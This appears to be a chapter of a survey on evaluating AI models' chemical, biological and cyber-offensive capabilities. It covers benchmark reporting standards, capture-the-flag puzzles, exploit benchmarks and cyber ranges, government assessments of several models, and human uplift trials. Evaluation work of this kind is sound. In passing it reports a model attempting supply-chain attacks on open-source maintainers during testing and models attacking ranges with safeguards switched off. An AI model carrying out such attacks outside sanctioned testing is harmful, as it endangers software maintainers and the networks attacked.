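Readers can judge results like these only if developers explain how they got them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks such as question sets, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They compare it to the reporting rules for clinical trials, and cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests as a warning of what can happen when a company controls the evidence for its own safety claims.

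The STREAM standard has 28 criteria in six groups. A developer should explain which threat a test is relevant to and what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out. It should also describe how graders marked the answers, which version of the model was tested and with which safeguards, how much the scores varied, and how human experts did. The last group covers interpretation, including what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong and how much time staff had to study the results before release. STREAM rates only the reporting, so a badly designed test could score well if the developer described it fully.

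*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed. Of the 23 criteria in the paper's summary, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question and describing fully how testers had tried to get the best performance from the model.

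The reports also varied a lot. On each company's best-described test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. Reed and McCaslin had helped write the standard, as had Righetti, so they were not neutral about its value, but they invited the companies to dispute the ratings. They had also chosen reports that were unusually detailed for the time, which suggests that the rest of the industry was doing worse.

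Small omissions could change what a reader concluded. Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and showed steady improvement. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the others. OpenAI used an easier version of VCT, in which the model picks a single answer, and reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the version SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a real improvement that didn't show up on the easier version.

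Some of these gaps have since narrowed. OpenAI's card for Astra uses the harder version of VCT and gives the number of questions and an expert baseline for all four question sets. Anthropic prints its experts' rating scales in full. But at least one gap remained in November 2026. Under STREAM, developers should state what score would have changed their decision, and Mowshowitz still had to ask this about Anthropic's.

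McCaslin and colleagues recommend that when details are too dangerous to publish, the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in its report. UK AISI or CAISI could do this for biology and chemistry. The standard doesn't cover nuclear weapons, but the same approach would suit nuclear testing well. The NNSA could state that it had tested a particular model, and whether the developer had addressed its concerns, without publishing any questions or scores.

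## How is the ability to carry out cyberattacks tested?

Testers can let a model attempt a cyberattack, which they can't do with a biological attack. They build a practice target, usually cut off from the internet, give the model ordinary hacking tools and record how far it gets. This is closer to real misuse than a written exam on biological viruses, but the testers still choose how big the target is, how well it is defended and how much the model is told at the start. Most published tests use a puzzle, a piece of software with a known flaw, or a simulated network.

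### Capture-the-flag puzzles

A capture-the-flag puzzle is a small program or website that hides a secret piece of text, the "flag", behind a security weakness. A model that produces the flag has solved the puzzle, so nobody needs to judge its answer. UK AISI has 96 short tasks built on this idea, sorted by the experience a person would need to solve them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels, from people with a technical background but little knowledge of security to experts with ten or more years in the field.

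Testers can run hundreds of puzzles because each one takes few resources. Puzzles also let them examine one skill at a time, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. But every puzzle is known to have a solution, while a real attacker may spend a week on a system that has no weakness they can reach, and has to decide when to give up and look elsewhere.

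Many of the puzzles have also become too easy for the newest models. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. At the end of that month, UK AISI's report on GPT-5.5 gave scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos, according to Digital Today. The gap between Mythos's two scores is larger than the gap between the two models, so this test is a weak basis for ranking them. GPT-5.5 also took less than 11 minutes to finish one task that UK AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours.

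### Benchmarks of known flaws

The next kind of test targets real software. The testers take an old version with a flaw that its makers have since fixed, tell the model about the flaw, and ask it to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Real attackers do much the same when a company publishes a fix. They study the fix to work out what was wrong, then attack people who haven't installed the update.

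Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 such flaws, all from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model can earn up to 16 flags for each flaw. The easiest are for reaching the faulty code and making the program crash, and the hardest are for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. A model's score is the share of all the flags it collects, so a model could score 20% without fully exploiting any of the flaws.

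A benchmark like this can show that a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack, but not that it would have found the weakness itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits. It found no benchmark for detecting flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve.

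The highest possible score may also be well below 100%. ExploitGym, a larger benchmark, tests models on 898 software flaws, and its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of them allow arbitrary code execution. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, therefore treats 65% as a perfect score. A score of 60% might look mediocre even though it is close to the maximum.

### Cyber ranges

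A cyber range is a simulated network of several computers. The model gets a goal and has to plan the attack, carry it out over many steps and recover when something fails. UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

The model starts with access to the company's network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps form nine milestones, which let testers measure partial progress. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. That is more than a model can process at once, so the software condenses the record of earlier work as the run continues.

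UK AISI put the cost of such a run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It expected recent models to get further with a budget above 100 million tokens.

Ranges are the tests closest to a real attack, but The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company network. Nobody is defending it, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route to the database. A success therefore shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network once it is inside.

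Failures are harder to interpret. A model may stop because it can't do the next step or because it has lost track of a long plan, and UK AISI can't tell which just from how far the model got. For example, the first version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested failed on the Cooling Tower range, which focuses on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers, so UK AISI learned little from the failure about the model's skill with industrial systems.

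### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) three weeks later. The assessment covers cyber capabilities, agent hijacking and safeguards. For the cyber tests, CAISI used ExploitBench and its own CTF-Archive, a public set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University.

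CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. It chose a compressed version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, because Z.ai appears to give its customers the same one. To check that neither the compression nor a set-up mistake had weakened the model, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching results. CAISI accessed the American models through their developers' online services.

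CAISI tested the American models, Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with their system-level safeguards switched off so that filters around the model would not block its work. GLM-5.2 had no such filters, since someone who downloads it gets only the model. CAISI did not remove any model's training to refuse requests, which is a model-level safeguard, so the American scores could be slightly too low if those models sometimes refused tasks they could have done. In a separate check on ten ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused.

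CAISI also limited each model to 300 messages per task on ExploitBench and one million "weighted" tokens per puzzle on CTF-Archive. Tokens the model wrote counted in full, while those it read counted for much less. These limits make the comparison fairer, but an attacker with more money could exceed them.

| Model | ExploitBench, % of flags | CTF-Archive, % of puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
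| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |

GLM-5.2 came last on both tests. It solved about 112 of the 285 puzzles, compared with about 201 for GPT-5.5. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was well behind the best closed American models.

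Which model ranks first depends on the test. Mythos Preview led by 16.5 percentage points on ExploitBench, far more than the margins of error. GPT-5.5 led by 4.9 points on CTF-Archive, which could easily be chance given margins of nearly three points on each score. The ExploitBench result is more relevant to a company worried about attackers exploiting browsers that its staff have not updated. However, ExploitBench's margins of error don't account for all 41 flaws coming from a single piece of software.

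Both benchmarks are public, so developers may have trained on them, and the software engineering results in the same assessment give some reason to worry about this. GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by about 14 points on a well-known public benchmark and by 38 on a private one that CAISI wrote. This doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 was trained on the public questions, because the two benchmarks involve different work and the public one is nearly solved, which leaves less room for scores to differ. CAISI had no equivalent private test of cyber skill in this assessment.

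### How CAISI combines the scores

CAISI also puts all the models on a single scale of cyber ability, using item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. If one student answers 20 easy questions correctly and another answers 15 hard ones, you can't tell from their marks alone who is better, so the method estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together.

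CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of completing it. CAISI then sets the scale so that every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, as in chess ratings.

The same gap on the chart can make a large difference to the chance of success on some tasks and hardly any on others, because a 400-point gap multiplies the odds of success by ten, not the chance. A model with a 25% chance of solving a task succeeds once for every three failures, so its odds are 1 to 3. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 3, which is a chance of 10/13, or about 77%. If the weaker model already had a 90% chance, the stronger one would have only about a 99% chance.

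On this scale, GLM-5.2 scored close to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The scale lets CAISI compare models that were given different tests and estimate missing results. For example, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive puzzles and used those results to estimate a score of 32% for the full set.

The method assumes one underlying cyber ability and that a task hard for one model is hard for all. The table gives some reason to doubt this, since GPT-5.5 did at least as well as Mythos Preview on puzzles but far worse on exploits. The combined scale is good for describing a trend over several years, but the separate scores are more useful to a defender who wants to know what a particular model can do.

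UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 independently and reached a similar estimate. The model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's short tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, on The Last Ones. UK AISI therefore put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It considers the range result weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. Still, the two institutes used mostly different tests, so their similar estimates are stronger evidence together than either is alone.

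### How big a jump was Mythos?

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, some people suspected the company of exaggerating the model's hacking ability. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on several benchmarks, and that its release had not led to a disaster.

UK AISI's cyber range results supported Anthropic's account. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic later gave UK AISI a newer checkpoint. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

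The disagreement arose partly because testers had different checkpoints. Some outside testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the companies that Anthropic chose for early access had the stronger one. Epoch AI adds that several of the benchmarks used for the comparison were nearly solved. Two models that both score close to the maximum can look equal even if one is much better.

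Epoch AI combined the benchmarks into an index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five months. These ranges overlap a little, but Mythos Preview was also well ahead at building exploits in CAISI's ExploitBench scores from the following month, so the jump looks real.

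UK AISI also measures the trend by task length. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its short tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend, but UK AISI could not tell by how much, because the models solved nearly all of its longest tasks and only six tasks in the suite would take a person eight hours or more. UK AISI had capped the models at 2.5 million tokens per task, a small budget, because without the cap they succeeded too often for it to calculate a figure.

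The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview arrived. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so companies were searching far harder than before. With the same spending on the search, an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

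There is some evidence that older models could have done so. AISLE, a startup, reported that even some small open models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. But recognising a flaw in a piece of code may be much easier than searching a large program for it. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software that other programs use to transfer data, had already run several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

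Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws and perhaps as good as an elite researcher at finding them, but that earlier models were already very good at finding them. It thinks the model's main advantage in finding flaws is that it wastes less of people's time, because it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. The curl result fits this only loosely, because four of the five reports were false alarms, although four is not many to check. To settle the question, someone would have to give an older and a newer model the same code and budget, and count what each found.

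### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI tested the model together and published their results on 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. As in the GLM-5.2 assessment, the institutes switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models.

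Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The gap was even wider at the highest level, arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 did not achieve on any of the 41 flaws and the American models achieved on an average of 20. The institutes did not name the American models, but the group probably included one stronger than Mythos Preview, because its average was far above the 57.2% that Mythos Preview had scored in CAISI's assessment two weeks earlier.

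GLM-5.2 scored 24% in this assessment, compared with 21.4% two weeks earlier. The change is too small to affect the comparison with Kimi K3, but it shows that a gap of two or three points between separate reports may not reflect a real difference in ability.

Kimi K3 performed at about the level of Opus 4.6, a model from February, in the range tests. The table shows the published averages for The Last Ones, all with a limit of 100 million tokens.

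| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Leading American models, July 2026 | 28.5 | Not stated |

The averages don't show how much the attempts varied. Kimi K3 typically got about halfway through the range, but it completed it in one of ten attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can make ten attempts. By then four closed models that anyone could use had also completed the range, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. The Last Ones had been too hard for any model to complete until April, but by July it no longer distinguished the leading models very well.

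Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The institutes also placed it above GLM-5.2 on CAISI's combined scale, but with a wide margin of error because they had only its ExploitBench results. Those results are a weak basis for an overall rating of cyber ability, and the institutes rightly called the assessment preliminary.

### Results from autumn 2026

In July, CAISI was using ExploitBench as one of its two main cyber tests. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 100% on the benchmark. Testers can therefore no longer use it to tell the very best models apart, although it remains useful for less capable ones.

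*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives results on harder tasks. In Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, a model looks for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Epoch AI could not find a good public benchmark for this ability in June.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
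| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, complete attacks | 27% | 59% |

The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, is large at every level except Elite. The difficulty labels are questionable, because GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Either there are too few challenges at each level for a reliable comparison, or the labels don't reflect what is difficult for models.

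CyScenarioBench, another Irregular test, resembles a cyber range. Developers other than OpenAI have published scores on it, and Irregular told Epoch AI in June that the scores were comparable between companies. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, scored 36.7%. Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. If the test has not changed since, Astra's 59% puts it well ahead of them all.

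A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's top level of cyber risk, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical. UK AISI's newest range tests something close to the second condition.

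The range, Zero Energy, imitates the office network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, a security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Zero Energy has much stronger protections than The Last Ones. The designers did not deliberately leave a way in, so a model has to find a route they did not know about.

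UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that two OpenAI models had solved the range the first time it was used. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and a technical fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these are not results for the public versions.

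Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both are very cheap for an attack on a company. The medians are a better guide than GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, which news reports concentrated on and which took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. UK AISI spent five months building the test network, and some of the coverage contrasted this with the model's five hours, but UK AISI has not published a time for human attackers.

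UK AISI was most struck by how the models got into the network. The models treated this as a research problem, testing their own ideas about the network's weak points and making or fixing tools along the way. UK AISI had not seen this on any earlier range. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the weaknesses that UK AISI disclosed in the test. The most important was a configuration mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the designers had intended. The models had no passwords, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The result is therefore much better evidence that the models can move through a protected network than that they can break into one from outside. UK AISI plans to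 test these two abilities separately in the next version.

Zero Energy had automatic defences but no security staff watching for intruders. This matters a good deal because a competent team would have plenty of time to notice an attack that takes a model 15 hours. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud systems, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. UK AISI considers the results a minimum for what the models can do. That is fair for this network, but the models might not do as well against one defended by people.

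A week later, UK AISI published results for an open-weight model on ranges of intermediate difficulty. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three new networks with stronger protections than The Last Ones. On one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. That difference is too small to show that Kimi is better. Neither model completed Zero Energy.

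Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Mythos 5, and published its weights in November. UK AISI's July estimate of a gap of four to seven months has broadly held. The leading closed models have improved since June, but anyone can now download a model that matched Mythos 5 on these ranges and refused none of the tasks.

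## Do test scores show how much a model would help a real attacker?

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That summer, 77 beginners spent eight weeks in a laboratory with access to o3 and other leading models. Four of them finished the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 beginners who had only the internet. o3's score was valid, but it was a poor guide to what beginners could do with the model.

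A test score measures how well a model answers questions that experts wrote. An attacker has to think of the right questions, notice wrong answers, get hold of materials and do the work by hand. If most attackers fail at the practical stage, a model that excels at theory may help them very little. But a model with a mediocre average score might help a lot if it is good at the one step that usually stops people. NIST's list of open questions includes how well tests before release predict a model's risks afterwards.

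### How an uplift study works

An uplift study directly measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers recruit people, usually assign them at random to work with or without a model, and compare how the two groups do on the same task. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more motivated than those who don't. Both groups can normally use the internet, since a real attacker could too. The task is a harmless stand-in, such as producing a virus used in gene therapy instead of a dangerous one.

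For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers experienced in this work and discussed 16 studies with them. Biology was the most common subject. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies, for security or commercial reasons. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how developers run their own trials.

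Many of the difficulties arise because AI changes so quickly. A developer may update a model halfway through a study, so that early and late participants use different products. Researchers can freeze one version, but their results will then describe a model that people may have stopped using. To keep a comparison group from using AI, researchers also have to block the AI-written answers that search engines now put above ordinary results, and a group without AI looks less and less like the public.

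One interviewee complained that people often confuse how well users can do a task with AI today and how well they would do it a few years after a model's launch, once they had more practice. A trial measures current performance, but a government worried about a release mostly needs to know how well users would do later.

On 24 November 2026, CAISI published a first draft of its official guidance, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST SP 2400-801). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the government's new name for AI. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the public can comment until 22 February 2027, so the final guidance may differ. An earlier CAISI draft, NIST AI 800-2, covered automated benchmarks, which ExecutiveGov describes as better suited to structured tasks than to tests involving people. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for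 Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced that earlier draft, acknowledged that consistent practices for AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge".

Shared practices would help because the existing studies are hard to compare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have disagreed about who counts as a non-expert, what to compare the model with and how to score the results. The trials below differ in all of these ways.

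### The laboratory trial with beginners

The trial with the 153 beginners is the largest public one held in a physical biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran it at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions for reaching those goals.

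The group with AI could use any leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 from about two weeks before the end. The other group could search the web and watch videos, but the researchers blocked AI tools on its devices and network. Four of its 76 members admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

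The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the harmless virus. In the AI group, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The interval includes 1, the ratio at which the models would have made no difference.

The AI group did better on some smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with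 a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Their other statistical models gave broadly similar pooled estimates but different ones for individual tasks. These differences show why evaluators should be explicit about the statistical model behind their results, as NIST argues in another document, AI 800-3.

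The participants' records suggest some reasons why the models didn't help more. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got wrong the particular DNA sequences and materials that participants needed, and a beginner may not notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

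An expert might get more out of the same model by asking better questions and catching its errors. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the danger from a trained biologist who wants help with an unfamiliar technique. It also left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do, and it did not require anyone to combine the separate tasks into a complete project.

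### Why finding no difference can be weak evidence

The main result depends on only nine people who succeeded. If the internet group's true success rate was 6.6%, the confidence interval includes success rates with AI from roughly 1.6% to 17%. A government would presumably react very differently to a rate of 1.6% than to one of 17%.

The ordinary formula for sample size shows how many people a trial needs. If p₁ is the success rate without a model and p₂ the rate with one, the number of people required in each group is approximately

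n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. To tell a 5% success rate from a 10% one, the part in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.09, or 0.1375. Dividing by 0.05² gives 55, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 430 people per group. The number falls quickly as the difference grows:

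| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 5% | 15% | About 140 |
| 5% | 25% | About 46 |
| 50% | 60% | About 385 |
| 50% | 70% | About 90 |

Hong and colleagues thought about 75 people per group would be enough because they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. All of these predictions were too high. With so few beginners finishing, the researchers calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

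A trial of 860 people on the same schedule would take more than 130,000 hours of laboratory time, so nobody is likely to run one for every new model. A smaller trial could measure progress through the intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, because many more people complete those. But reaching step 12 may not make an attack any more likely if nobody finishes the process.

The trial's results still make it unlikely that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virus-makers, because a difference that large would have shown up even in groups of this size. That conclusion may not hold for today's models. Almost six months passed between the end of the trial and its publication, and developers have released several generations of models since the trial began.

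### Biology on a computer

A second trial with models of the same generation had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The problems came from eight sets of tests, including the virology questions, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

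The most likely explanation for the contrast is that a model can supply almost the whole answer to a computer-based problem, while a person still has to do the physical work of a laboratory task, such as growing living cells. If this is right, a high score on written questions is good evidence that a model will help people with written questions, but much weaker evidence that it will help them in a laboratory.

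In Zhang and colleagues' study, only ten people without a science background did the written tests, each alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific and programming experience, and most of them did only one task. Everybody knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. The comparison with experts is a little uncertain because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Still, the interval starts at 2.63, which leaves little doubt that the models helped.

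Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often beat people who were using models. The participants must sometimes have asked poor questions or replaced correct answers with worse ones of their own. An uplift study is therefore not conclusive, because it measures the users' skill along with the model's ability, and users can improve without a new model release. But Hong and colleagues found some evidence that using AI more isn't enough to improve results, since the people who used it most in their laboratory were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

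### Written plans for all four kinds of weapon

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran one of the largest CBRN trials so far. They had 527 non-experts write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had only the internet, and another had an unreleased AI model from the start. A third wrote plans without the model and then used it to revise them on a second day. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Sixty-seven specialists, who did not know which plans involved AI, judged whether the plans were accurate and complete and how likely they were to work.

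Gupta and colleagues called an uplift "material" only if it was statistically significant after a correction for making many comparisons, equaled at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

Specialists judged the model's instructions to be at expert level or better in 69% of the chemical cases they rated and 68% of the radiological ones. However, access to the model did not materially improve the chemical plans over what people could write using the internet. Without that comparison group, an assessment based only on the model's output would have treated the chemical and radiological results as equally worrying.

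A strict rule reduces false alarms but misses some real effects. A model that greatly helps people starting from nothing but does little for those who already have a plan would not meet the test for material uplift, even though many governments worry about attackers who are starting from nothing. In at least one field, the effects on new and revised plans were both statistically significant but went in opposite directions. The results table also lists a verdict for each field without a margin of error, so readers can't tell from it how close the other fields came to meeting the test.

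Nobody carried out the plans, so the specialists had to estimate the chance of success by reading them. This matters especially for the radiological finding, because an attacker with a better plan would still need to get the radioactive material. The nuclear exercise was about smuggling material, so it provides no evidence about whether the model could help design a weapon.

Amazon responded to the radiological result by training the model against the kinds of help it had identified and updating its content filter. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the tests, the model no longer crossed their thresholds. Amazon was checking its own product, but a trial is more useful when it leads to a specific fix and a second test than when it only produces a score.

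Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller trial, which compared an early version of the company's Beam model with Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, to see which gave beginners more help in planning a biological attack. The trial involved no laboratory work, one participant's result was far from the others, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. These results can't support Reflection's conclusion that neither model offers beginners material help. Two models that both help a great deal would also get similar results, and the trial had too few participants to rule out even a large difference.

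Reflection sensibly compared its model with one that attackers can already download, which indicates how much risk a new release adds. But this doesn't show how much the model helps compared with the internet, and the difference between the two results will grow as more capable models become freely available.

### Trials of cyberattacks

UK AISI commissioned a randomised trial on cyberattacks from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial concerned attackers below expert level, who might benefit most from a model's help.

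With 157 people split evenly into two groups, a trial can reliably detect a rise in success from 50% to about 72%, but would often miss a rise to 60%. RAND's trial also ended before Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so its participants used older models than those that now complete whole simulated attacks.

*Beyond Automation* (2026) reports a controlled study of penetration testing, in which people try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Participants with AI performed better on average, but they were also much more likely to test systems outside the limits they had been given. Neither a benchmark of the model alone nor a count of successful attacks would have shown this second effect. It matters to companies whose security staff use these tools.

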